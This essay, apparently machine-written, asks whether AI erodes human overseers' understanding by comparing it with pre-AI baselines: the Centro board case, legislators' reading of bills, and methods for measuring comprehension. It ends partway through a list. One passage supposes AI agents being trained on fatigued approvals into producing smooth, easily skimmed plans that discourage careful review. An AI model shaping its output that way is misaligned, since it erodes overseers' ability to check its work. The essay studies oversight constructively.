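# How Well Human Overseers Understood What They Approved Before AI, and What That Means for AI-Assisted Oversight

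## Oversight roles and the claim that AI erodes understanding

An oversight role is a position that requires someone to approve other people's work before it takes effect. Legislators vote on bills written by drafters and staff. Company directors approve accounts prepared by the finance department, judges sign search warrants requested by the police, regulators clear products based on the manufacturer's file, and peer reviewers advise journals on other scientists' papers. Approval is meant to ensure that someone other than the author reviews the work and that an identifiable person is accountable for it.

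AI systems now produce part of the work that such people approve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). In a growing literature, researchers argue that the people who approve this work understand less and less of it. Whether their understanding has fallen, and by how much, depends on how well they understood such work before AI came into common use.

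### One approval from start to finish

On 6 September 2007 the directors of Centro, an Australian property group, met to approve its accounts for the year that had ended in June. *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (Federal Court of Australia, 2011) describes each party's role. Staff had prepared the accounts. An audit committee of three directors was responsible for overseeing that preparation and reporting to the full board, so the other directors received material that colleagues had already reviewed. Outside auditors had also examined the figures. The seven directors, six of them from outside management, then resolved that the accounts gave a true and fair view.

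The accounts wrongly listed about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as non-current, so money due within a year appeared to be due later. They also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had given after the financial year ended. The accounts of Centro's sister group, Centro Retail, misclassified another $500 million of debt. An investor who relied on the accounts to judge whether Centro could pay its debts over the next twelve months would have been misled.

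The corporate regulator sued, and in June 2011 the court found that all the directors had breached their duty of care. The chief financial officer, sued alongside them, had already admitted contraventions. The judge did not fault the directors' honesty or ability, and called them "intelligent, experienced and conscientious people". He held that directors may delegate the preparation of the books, but each must personally read and understand the accounts before adopting them. Spotting the error did not require a specialist, because the directors knew or should have known of the omitted matters and the accounting concepts were not complicated. *For Directors, A Wake-Up Call from Down Under* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) points out that the auditors and the company's employees had missed the error too. The court later decided that the judgment itself, with its embarrassment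 and damage to reputation, was enough punishment for the non-executive directors.

### The basic terms

An *overseer* is a person whose approval someone else's work needs before it takes effect. Centro's directors were overseers of the accounts.

*Comprehension* means understanding a document or decision well enough to explain it, predict its effects and notice what is wrong with it. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a director might be able to explain what a current liability is and know that the group has large loans to refinance, but still not notice that the page in front of the board lists those loans in the wrong column.

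Overseers rarely work alone, and they learn much of what they know about a document from other people. *Delegated understanding* means relying on another person who has read and understood the material. This can be reasonable, but it fails when nobody further down the chain has understood the material either, which is roughly what happened at Centro. *Rubber-stamping*, which is worse, means giving approval that the overseer would have given whatever the document said. An overseer who misses an error has not necessarily rubber-stamped the document, since people also miss errors in documents they have read carefully.

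The remaining terms concern change over time. Suppose that the reviewers in an office caught 40 of every 100 errors in 2015 and catch 25 today. The *baseline*, the earlier level used for comparison, is 40, and the fall is 15. Part of the fall may have causes other than AI, such as longer documents or fewer staff. Suppose that because of these, the office would catch only 34 errors today even if nobody in it used AI. That figure is the *counterfactual*, the level comprehension would be at now without AI. *Erosion* is the part of the fall that AI use caused, which here is 34 minus 25, or 9 errors in every 100, while the other causes account for the remaining 6.

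Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. Researchers have to estimate it, for example from similar people who do not use AI.

### The erosion claim

The claim that automation erodes human understanding is older than the AI systems it is now applied to. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can, leaving the human operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

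Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator changing the level of a process by hand can bring it smoothly to the new value in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge decays too, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often, and because they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on former manual operators who were "riding on their skills", which the next generation would have no chance to acquire.

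Monitoring was no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Many signatures are given with the same inattention. Operators were also asked to judge whether a computer's decisions were acceptable, even though the company had installed it because it made those decisions better than they did. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

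Bainbridge's baseline was the earlier, practised operators who ran the process by hand. Bainbridge concedes that these operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use to control the process, but may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes in other variables.

Because of that starting point, the argument fits a programmer who used to write code and now approves code from an AI system better than it fits a company director. Directors never drafted the accounts, so they lose no daily practice when an AI system drafts them. Their understanding could still erode if they read AI summaries in place of the accounts, or if the accountants they rely on came to understand the figures less well.

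The 2026 versions of this claim keep Bainbridge's mechanism and extend it to nearly all knowledge work. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, describes competence as an asset that "quietly depreciates, task by task" as the overseer hands work to the system. Its author calls one part of this the deskilling cycle. The system does the task and the person moves into quality assurance, which takes expertise that comes from doing the task. The example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and at some point loses the feel for what a draft has strategically left out. The article argues that oversight eventually "stops being a safeguard and becomes a signature", and that more capable AI makes the deskilling worse because people hand over more to it.

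Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the starkest version of the claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They discuss AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and occasionally stop to ask the user's permission. Users who have to grant permission repeatedly stop looking closely at what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and users gradually lose the skill to judge the work because they no longer do it themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Developers may use approvals as a training signal. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can push the system towards smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim,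 making careful review less likely. They present this loop as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed.

Other papers differ mainly in how certain they are and how they expect understanding to decline. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, hold that AI assistance "erodes users' ability to explain, verify, or intervene", and that the loss stays hidden because the assistance compensates for it. They expect work to continue as normal until something unusual happens and the overseer has to reconstruct what the system did, at which point oversight collapses rather than declining gradually. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) is more cautious, saying only that researchers who do less hands-on work "could lose" the detailed understanding they need to identify errors.

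Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a pseudonymous colleague who thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written output without comprehending it is "meaningless".

### A comparison with one side missing

"Erodes", "degrades" and "depreciates" all imply that overseers' comprehension used to be higher, and by enough to matter. Supporting that claim requires measuring comprehension in overseers who work with AI and in overseers who work without it, but most statements of the claim include at best the measurement with AI.

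The World Economic Forum article takes its main figure for human performance from flight-simulator studies, in which pilots with an automated aid made errors in around 55% of the scenarios where they could have checked the information for themselves. The article does not report how often pilots without the aid missed the same problems, and the harm from automation is the difference between the two rates. The aid did great damage if unaided pilots erred 10% of the time, but hardly mattered if they erred 50% of the time. The article later says that in many cases today's overseers could no longer do the job without AI, but it gives no figure for today or for any earlier date.

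Mitchell and colleagues draw on a much larger body of research, including experiments that compare people who use AI with people who do not. These comparisons are relevant to how AI could erode understanding, but they mostly concern people doing a task such as writing an essay. Mitchell and colleagues do not quantify how well overseers understood what they approved before AI agents existed. They respond at length to three objections: that people will adapt, that better tools will solve the problem, and that well-aligned AI will need no overseers. These objections do not include the possibility that overseers' understanding was already low before AI agents.

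Few studies compare people's work before and after AI, and those that do don't directly measure how well overseers understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers now write fewer comments per line of code as output rises, but they measured comments, not comprehension. In medicine, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases and found only one study that measured what doctors could do unaided before and after AI became routine. Those doctors were endoscopists, who examine patients themselves rather than approve a colleague's work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) nevertheless cites that study as one of two supports for a general statement that expertise erodes, while *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the study as contested. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that little is known about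 how the quality of people's oversight changes as they supervise AI agents day after day.

None of this refutes the claim that AI erodes understanding. Bainbridge's mechanism is plausible, and the programmers' own accounts are hard to dismiss, but we cannot tell from a plausible mechanism how much understanding was lost.

### The opposing suspicion

Many overseers may never have understood what they signed. If so, some of the poor understanding that people now blame on AI predates it, and AI has only made it more noticeable.

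Official and academic writers already doubt that human approval achieves much. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not in itself produce better outcomes, and considers common assumptions about human monitoring too optimistic. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, says that people easily become "mere rubber stampers" and that the EU's AI Act assumes its overseers have "almost superhuman capacities". Both sources are about people who supervise automated systems. They give reason to expect little of human overseers in general, but they do not measure how well people oversaw work done by other people.

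Centro bears on that more directly, because its board missed a large error in the accounts in 2007 and AI played no part. The directors were able and had the support of an audit committee and outside auditors. In the judge's view, the error was easy to see for anyone who applied their mind to the accounts. The Federal Court of Australia records a defence argument that a duty on directors to read and understand the accounts in this way would cause Australia's boardrooms "to empty overnight". Lawyers say what helps their clients, but that argument would have had little force if all directors had already been reading accounts that way. If approval without comprehension is meaningless, as Bodkin and colleagues hold, then the Centro board's approval was also meaningless.

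Still, one lawsuit cannot show how well directors typically understood what they approved, because courts see the approvals that went wrong. If a board had spotted $1.5 billion of misclassified debt before publication, it would have had the accounts corrected, and the matter would not have reached court. We need studies of ordinary approvals, including those where nothing went wrong, to know whether Centro's directors were typical.

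A low baseline limits how much understanding AI can have taken from the people who sign, since reviewers who would catch only 10 errors in 100 without AI cannot lose more than those 10. But people who hold the suspicion can overlook that a low baseline doesn't limit the loss among those who prepare what gets signed. A director who never understood the accounts may have been safe enough for years because an accountant did. If that accountant now passes on figures from an AI system without working through them, the company has lost its only real check, although the director understands as much as before.

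The dispute is about how well legislators, directors, judges, regulators and peer reviewers understood what they approved before AI was in common use, and how far that should determine what is demanded of overseers now. Measurement can settle only the first question. If past overseers prove to have understood little, some people will conclude that a low standard is good enough for AI-assisted oversight, and others that the old standard was never good enough.

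## What comprehension is and how it can be measured

A signature is good evidence that someone approved a document but weak evidence that they understood it, since people also sign documents they have not opened. Researchers have looked for better evidence using methods that range from computer logs to deliberately planted mistakes, but these methods do not all measure the same thing. For example, a log can establish that a judge opened a file, but not that the judge noticed a wrong address in it.

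### Four levels

An overseer can engage with a document at four levels: opening it, reading it, understanding it and noticing its errors. Understanding here means only being able to explain the document and predict its effects, so comprehension requires noticing its errors as well.

An overseer can reach any of these levels without reaching the next. A director who opens the board papers, jumps to the resolution on the last page and closes the file has opened the papers without reading them. A legislator may read every line of a bill and understand very little, because bills often amend older laws with instructions such as "in section 12(3), for 'may' substitute 'must'", and the legislator cannot tell what will change without seeing the older law. A peer reviewer who understands a drug trial well may still not notice that the results table covers 20 fewer patients than the trial enrolled.

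The levels are not strictly ordered, because an expert can find a fatal error without reading everything. For example, a statistician might turn straight to the methods section of a paper that claims to report a randomised trial and see that the patients chose their own treatment. That flaw is enough to recommend rejection after reading one page. Recommending publication would require reading more, because approving a document implies that it has no serious flaws. A quick refusal is therefore less worrying than a quick approval, and a study that pools the two will make overseers look more careless than they are.

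### Traces of opening and reading

Access logs are the easiest evidence to collect, because software that circulates documents usually records who opened a file and when, and sometimes which pages appeared on the screen. If a director has no entry in the log and had no other copy, the director did not open the document. But people often print documents or have an assistant download them, and the log then understates what they read. It can also overstate reading, as when someone opens a file only to check a date.

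Timestamps can also indicate whether an overseer had time to read a document in full. At 250 words a minute, a 1,500-word document takes six minutes to read. An overseer who approved it two minutes after opening it would have had to read 750 words a minute to finish it.

However, 250 words a minute is an ordinary pace for an adult, so someone who took five minutes may simply read quickly. A true *minimum reading time* must be based on a speed that few people exceed. At 400 words a minute, the minimum is 3 minutes 45 seconds, and the two-minute approval is still well short of it. Using the higher speed misses some hasty reviews, but the researcher can be surer about the ones it catches. At either speed, the minimum can be used to rule out a full reading but not to confirm one, because a reviewer who took longer may have spent some of that time on something else.

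Familiar text weakens even this inference. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,500 words are standard paragraphs that the overseer has seen in hundreds of earlier documents and can recognise at a glance. The other 500 words take two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an overseer who approved the document in two minutes could have read everything new in it. An overseer who read a draft last week is in a similar position. This matters for the timestamps that researchers have from judges in Utah, because applications for search warrants contain a lot of standard wording. To conclude much from a short review, a researcher has to know how much of the text was new to that reader. However, a reader who skims a standard paragraph may miss the one word in it that someone has changed.

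### Questioning the overseer

Asking overseers about a document can show whether they understood it, but the result depends heavily on the questions. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) discusses a familiar problem in university mathematics, where students learn to state the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it to build a proof or to decide whether a given function satisfies it. An examiner who asked only for the definition would credit them with understanding they do not have. Similarly, a legislator may be able to repeat the official summary of a tax bill, but would find it harder to work out from that summary how the bill would affect a self-employed plumber who earned $60,000 last year.

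Osano's main argument is that a student's correct working is reasonable evidence of understanding only if the student had to produce it alone. Mathematics examiners cared about understanding but marked procedure because it was easy to mark. When an AI system can help, the working reflects both the student's competence and the system's assistance, and the examiner cannot tell how much came from each. An overseer's written answers now have the same weakness, so the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose have people explain their work without AI help.

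Oral questioning makes it harder to use outside help, but it distorts the result in other ways. Fluent speakers sound as if they understand more than they do. A question can also give away its answer. A director asked "Are all of these loans really due after next June?" will look at the loans again. Delayed questions also test memory, since a judge who understood an application in March may remember little of it by June. And overseers who know that questions are coming will prepare for them, so the results show how well they can understand a document when they try, which may be much better than how well they usually do.

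### Why self-report misleads

Asking overseers to rate their own understanding is far easier than examining them, and a survey can reach thousands of them at once. But people overrate themselves most on the kind of knowledge that oversight requires. The standard evidence comes from the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who in 2002 described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they can explain how things work in more depth than they can.

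*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of the mechanism, answered a question that required understanding it, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower, although they had not lost any knowledge of the items. A later calculation from two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies put the fall at 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating after explaining was lower than about 69% of the ratings before.

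The illusion was smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that it was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta. This pattern is a problem for surveys of overseers, because people are worst at judging their own understanding of mechanisms. A director can probably judge fairly well whether he knows the company's total debt, but less well whether he understands how that debt would behave if interest rates rose.

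Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also raised a reasonable objection to the original experiment. Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood a zipper without specifying what about it. Someone might give a high rating for knowing what a zipper does, then lower it on learning that the experimenters meant how the teeth lock together. To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate 15 devices and explain two of them, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students got the original wording, and others were told to rate how deeply they understood the physical workings. The clearer wording reduced the fall in ratings by 0.60 standard deviations across the two devices, and for the air pump it removed the illusion.

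The result comes from only two devices, but it suggests how to write a better survey. Legislators who say they understood a bill may mean that they know what it is for. They would probably give a more modest and more accurate answer if asked whether they could explain how section 4 changes who pays.

Part of the fall in ratings has nothing to do with the item a person tried to explain. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 participants, who rated their understanding of six items, explained one and then rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the items they hadn't explained. For example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms after trying to explain a zipper. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings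 fell too, in the second experiment by about half as much as those of the people who explained something. So asking the same question twice lowers the answer somewhat, and the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much someone had overestimated their understanding of one particular thing. I still doubt that self-ratings measure understanding well, because copying out a description of a room lowered them without changing what people knew about the items.

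Several conditions that enlarge the illusion are common in oversight roles. Gaviria and Corredor review studies in which people overestimated their understanding more when they thought others in their community understood the topic, or when experimenters told them it belonged to their own field. Graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their degree, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. A company director meets both conditions, working with accountants and auditors in a post that presumes financial competence. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found a larger illusion for topics people feel they ought to know about, but their 2024 experiment with 262 students found no such direct effect. None of the participants in these studies were overseers rating their understanding of documents they had approved.

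Self-report is especially risky for comparisons over time. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may count information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system as their own knowledge, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access becomes easier. If so, overseers could understand less than they did before AI but rate their understanding just as highly, and a survey repeated over that period would miss the decline.

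Self-reports are more useful when they go against the speaker's interest. Overseers whose job includes reading a document have a reason to say they read it and little reason to deny it, so when they admit they didn't, that is fairly good evidence.

### Counting errors and false alarms

In a *seeded-error test*, researchers put known errors into a document, send it to reviewers and count how many each one reports, as the *British Medical Journal* did in trials with its peer reviewers. The result does not depend on reviewers' assessments of themselves. The *detection rate* is the share of the errors present that a reviewer reports.

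If the detection rate is used alone, someone who objects to everything gets a perfect score. Suppose a document contains 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and four reviewers mark the statements they would refuse to approve. Marking a correct statement is a *false alarm*.

| Reviewer | Wrong statements marked (of 10) | Detection rate | Sound statements marked (of 90) | False-alarm rate | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
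|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 6 | 60% | 3 | 3% | 57 points |
| Objects to everything | 10 | 100% | 90 | 100% | 0 |
| Marks half at random | 5 | 50% | 45 | 50% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The reviewer who objects to everything has the highest detection rate of the four, and the one who marks statements at random has a rate almost as high as the careful reader's. Subtracting the false-alarm rate corrects for such indiscriminate marking, because the difference is zero for every reviewer whose marks are unrelated to whether a statement is true.

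False alarms are hard to count in real tests, because most documents contain errors that nobody planted, and an unexpected objection may be correct. Reviewers also don't report every error they notice. Someone who finds that a trial's randomisation failed may recommend rejection and see no point in listing the arithmetic slips, so the detection rate understates what the reviewer saw. The rate also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose to plant. A negative age is far easier to catch than a subtly wrong statistical model, so we can learn little from comparing a detection rate of 30% in one profession with 60% in another unless the errors were about equally hard to catch.

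Reviewers who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. Covert submission avoids this by sending a fabricated paper or application through the normal channel, so the overseer treats it like any other. But the result is usually a single yes or no. An approval might mean that nobody read the document, or that the overseer read it and reasonably assumed the applicant hadn't invented the data. If the testers pick targets they already suspect, the results will not represent the profession. If they send no sound document for comparison, they cannot calculate a false-alarm rate. The method also deceives people and wastes their time, which limits how often anyone can use it.

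Where planting errors is impractical, researchers can give the same document to two overseers who do not confer and compare their decisions. Overseers can often agree by chance. Two who each approve 90% of documents at random will agree on 82% of them, since both approve 81% and both refuse 1%. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. If two overseers with the same approval rates agreed on 85% of documents, their kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Even a high kappa may mean that both overseers missed the same problems, and a low one does not prove that either misunderstood the document, because they can understand it equally well and apply different standards.

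Lists of errors are more informative than verdicts. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 errors, another finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the errors in the document, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total, and the first reviewer caught half of them. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method tends to overstate the share of errors that reviewers caught, because both are likely to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

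### Approval without understanding

These instruments measure comprehension only if someone chooses to use them, and many oversight procedures record only the approval. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that much human oversight of AI agents is "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". Several coding agents, for example, ask users to approve or refuse commands whose consequences they cannot realistically assess in the time available. Users can satisfy that procedure by clicking "yes" without understanding anything. To require comprehension, a procedure would have to ask for something that users could not supply without it.

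Lumbroso does not object to short approvals, because even one word can follow real deliberation if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. Lumbroso describes rubber-stamping as approval "invariant to content". Nobody can identify rubber-stamping from a single approval, because it depends on what the overseer would have done with a different document.

Lumbroso proposes that every important decision be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. A developer who chooses one login system might write that she would switch to another if security reviewers insisted on being able to cut off access immediately. Lumbroso's *reconstruction test* checks such records when an AI agent made the decision. Someone who sees only the record predicts whether a given change to the task would change the agent's choice. The tester then gives the same model the original and changed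 tasks, both without the record, and compares the results with the prediction. Lumbroso has not yet run the test, and people may fill in the records badly. When Lumbroso's own project audited ten such conditions, all ten gave the cost of reversing the decision instead of what would trigger a reversal.

The test does not carry over directly to people, because a judge cannot unread an application. Researchers could approximate it by giving half of a group of judges a sound application and the other half the same application with a crucial fact removed. If both halves approved at the same rate, the approvals did not depend on that fact. The experiment would not identify which judges were rubber-stamping, but it could indicate how common the practice was.

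Adding an explanation to a request does not by itself ensure that the person who approves it understands it. Lumbroso cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same with language models, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when there was a source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice.

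Approval without recorded reasons also happens where no AI agent is involved. In Virginia, a form showed judges a ticked box when a statistical risk score favoured an alternative punishment for a nonviolent offender. The guidelines counted judges as compliant whether they followed the recommendation or ignored it and gave a sentence within the usual range, and required no reasons for either choice. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) later found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24% longer than those of White defendants. The compliance figures that the state published every year could not reveal this, and the procedure did not ensure that anyone could later find out why a particular judge had followed or ignored the box. As Lumbroso acknowledges, the study cannot show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap. It also does not show that the judges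 misunderstood the score, since they may have understood it and disagreed.

Some courts require judges to give reasons. A New Jersey judge who decides a civil case without a jury must state the facts and the legal conclusions, and in 1980 the state's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the trial judge had not explained how he estimated the award. A later reader can check such reasons against the evidence, even if the judge wrote them after deciding. A legislator's vote or a director's assent to a resolution usually comes without individual reasons.

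## How legislators understand the bills they vote on

Legislators usually vote without giving reasons, so most of the evidence about what they understand comes from asking them and the people who work around them. A researcher has also run an experiment, briefing legislators on some bills and not on others.

### What legislators say

Jones (2013) interviewed 49 people in the summer and autumn of 2009 about whether legislators read and understand bills. Only 19 of them were legislators, and only two of those sat in the US Congress, so the answers about Congress are mostly what staff and journalists think of its members.

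| Legislature | Legislators | Staff, officials and drafters | Journalists | Said legislators lack time to read every bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Parliament (Westminster) | 10 | 1 | 5 | 14 of 16 |
| Scottish Parliament | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 of 14 |
| US Congress | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 of 10 |

The question was whether legislators have time to read *all* bills before voting, so even someone who reads nine in ten would have to answer no. The comments are more informative than the counts. One British MP said he read the bills that interested him and thought this put him ahead of many colleagues. A congresswoman said that most legislators "rarely read the entirety of a bill". A congressional chief of staff said that any member who claimed to read every bill before it came to the floor was lying.

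Jones also asked whether most legislators "fully understand" the bills they vote on. At Westminster, five of the ten people who answered said legislators usually do not, and three said they do only sometimes. Scottish interviewees were more positive and often mentioned the work of committees, although one person who drafted bills there disagreed: "The dangerous ones are the ones that think they do." The Scottish Parliament passes only 10 to 20 acts a year, so its members may well know each one better. But people around Congress were also more positive than those at Westminster, even though Congress passes far more acts. The differences may simply reflect who answered and how polite they were.

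These admissions were not very embarrassing, since Jones did not name the interviewees and few of them thought it a significant problem that members rarely read bills. One MP did not think members were expected to understand bills fully. Still, the interviewees had no obvious reason to make themselves sound less diligent than they were. Most legislators almost certainly leave many bills unread, but the interviews can't show how much they understand of those bills.

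Jones thinks it is acceptable for members of Congress not to read every bill they vote on. Winning an election doesn't make someone an expert on farming, immigration and foreign policy, so members specialise and employ staff to cover the rest. Neither the US Constitution nor the rules of the House and Senate require members to read or understand bills. Jones expects that reading every bill would make legislation worse, because it would leave members little time for other work and pull them away from the subjects they know. Jones also argues that the dispute over reading bills distracts from what the bills contain. Opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-insurance law, complained so much about its length that they rarely mentioned the provisions they supported.

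The constitutional argument establishes only what members are allowed to do. Specialisation is a better defence, but it works only if someone has read the bill and what they know reaches the members who vote. Jones accepts something close to this, and would rather critics asked where legislators get their cues on how to vote.

### Who knows the text

The people in Congress who know a bill's wording are mostly unelected staff. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 of the roughly 650 congressional staff who work on drafting legislation. They volunteered, so they may have been more interested in drafting than their colleagues. One interviewee said, "Members don't read text. Most committee staff don't read text," and added that even the best members read only summaries.

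That was one person's view, but other interviewees described procedures consistent with it. In several committees, including the Senate Finance Committee, members vote on a plain-language explanation of what the bill would do, never on the statutory text, before the committee sends the bill to the full chamber. Members outside the committee do vote on the text, but they often rely on the committee's decision instead of doing their own research.

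Members of Congress always read documents that staff have written but "virtually never read statutory text", according to Cross and Gluck's *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (2020). The paper draws on interviews with more than 20 people from nine nonpartisan offices that serve Congress and 20 partisan staff who could describe those offices from outside. Nonpartisan lawyers in the Offices of the Legislative Counsel write most of the text of bills. Partisan staff typically send them a list of policy decisions, often as bullet points, and the lawyers turn it into a statute. The lawyers stay for about 25 years on average, while staff in political offices stay for about three. Members can also send questions to the Congressional Research Service, which handled more than 71,000 requests in the 2019 fiscal year.

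People in Congress know what its bills say, but no one group knows everything that matters. The lawyers know the wording, while Gluck and Bressman's interviewees regarded committee staff as the experts on a bill's subject matter. Cross (2020), in *Legislative History in the Modern Congress*, interviewed 30 congressional staff and concluded that committee staff know individual bills best. Members' legislative aides know them less well, because they divide their attention between policy and re-election, and members' press staff know them least. A member who is not on the relevant committee will probably turn first to an aide, who may have read only the committee's summary.

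### What a briefing changed

Many US state legislatures have far fewer staff than Congress. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment in one of them, a part-time legislature in an unnamed state. Zelizer worked there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group concerned with veterans' affairs, and studied 76 of the 99 members of the lower house.

The experiment covered 16 bills about veterans. Zelizer selected four at random for each legislator and explained them in a one-to-one meeting, using a short written report on each bill. One bill, for example, concerned a state scholarship that students lost after taking too many courses. It would have stopped military training courses from counting towards the limit, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer did not discuss which politicians or interest groups supported the bills, and told legislators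 that the caucus had not endorsed any of them.

Zelizer then counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills, that is, publicly added their names as supporters. Each legislator had four briefed bills and twelve unbriefed ones, which gave 304 briefed and 912 unbriefed legislator-bill pairs. Legislators cosponsored in 13.5% of the briefed cases and 8.1% of the unbriefed ones. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is a relative increase of more than 60%, but it amounts to about one extra cosponsorship for every 18 or 19 briefings. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 9.6 points.

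If legislators had already known what the bills did, hearing it again should have made little difference. Zelizer infers that a lack of information prevented about 40% of the cosponsorships that would otherwise have happened. This may overstate the role of knowledge, because the meetings also reminded legislators that the bills existed. The experiment had no group that heard only a bill's title, so we can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the explanation.

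Legislators in this state probably also knew less about veterans' bills than about most others, because the lower house had no committee for veterans' affairs and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Legislators often cosponsor a bill early, so one who knew little about it then might still have learned about it before a vote.

One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing was critical of the bill. Among legislators who did not get that briefing, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. These shares were 16 and 17 percentage points lower, respectively, among those who did.

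The briefed legislators had heard about an error in the bill, but the sponsor corrected it before asking for cosponsors on the floor and before the vote. Some of them still held back from the corrected bill, perhaps because they distrusted the correction or did not know about it. This is good evidence that information about a flaw can change votes, but it does not show that unbriefed legislators would have passed the defective version. Zelizer also cautions that this is a single bill, chosen for analysis after the fact, and may not be typical.

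Zelizer then used these data and a repeat of the experiment the following year to study legislators who had not been briefed on a bill but shared an office with someone who had. They also became more likely to support the bill, with an effect nearly 80% as large as that of a direct briefing. The effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators look to colleagues when they have to vote. A later article, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019), describes legislators as interdependent decision-makers, so that changing one mind can change several. The experiments could not show whether the briefed colleague explained the bill or the other legislator just copied the signature, in which case support spread without understanding.

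### Testing legislators directly

None of these researchers asked legislators questions about a bill they had just voted on. The Royal Statistical Society has tested British MPs, but on statistics in general. Masters, in *Behind the numbers*, reports that in the winter of 2021–22 a polling company asked 101 MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin. The answer is 25%, and 52% of the MPs got it right, compared with 40% of 97 MPs in 2011. The samples are small, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

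The most common mistake was to answer 50%, which 32% of MPs did in the later survey, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*. MPs still did about twice as well as the public. The society's *Heads or tails?* (2022) reports that one in four of the 2,001 British adults it surveyed answered the question correctly.

Another question was closer to what MPs were voting on during the pandemic. It described a virus test that gives a positive result to one in every 1,000 people who do not have the virus, and asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have it. Only 16% of MPs chose the correct answer, which was that there is not enough information to tell. The probability also depends on how common the virus is and how many infections the test misses. Suppose that a million people take the test and it misses no infections. If 100 of them have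 the virus, there will be about 1,000 false positives, and someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it. If 100,000 have the virus, the chance is about 99%.

The survey suggests that reading a bill would not be enough for many MPs to understand it when the case for it depends on statistics, though it did not measure their understanding of any particular bill. An MP who reads the evidence for a mass-testing programme and thinks a positive result means a 99.9% chance of infection will misjudge the programme. Asking a statistician would solve the problem, but the MP would first have to realise they needed to ask.

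### When delegated understanding works

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence themselves, if they have good reason to think someone else has it. A patient who takes a doctor's advice is usually in this position. Company directors rely on experts in a similar way, and the law gives them some right to do so.

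For a legislator, delegated understanding has four conditions:

- Someone has read the text.
- That person is competent to understand it.
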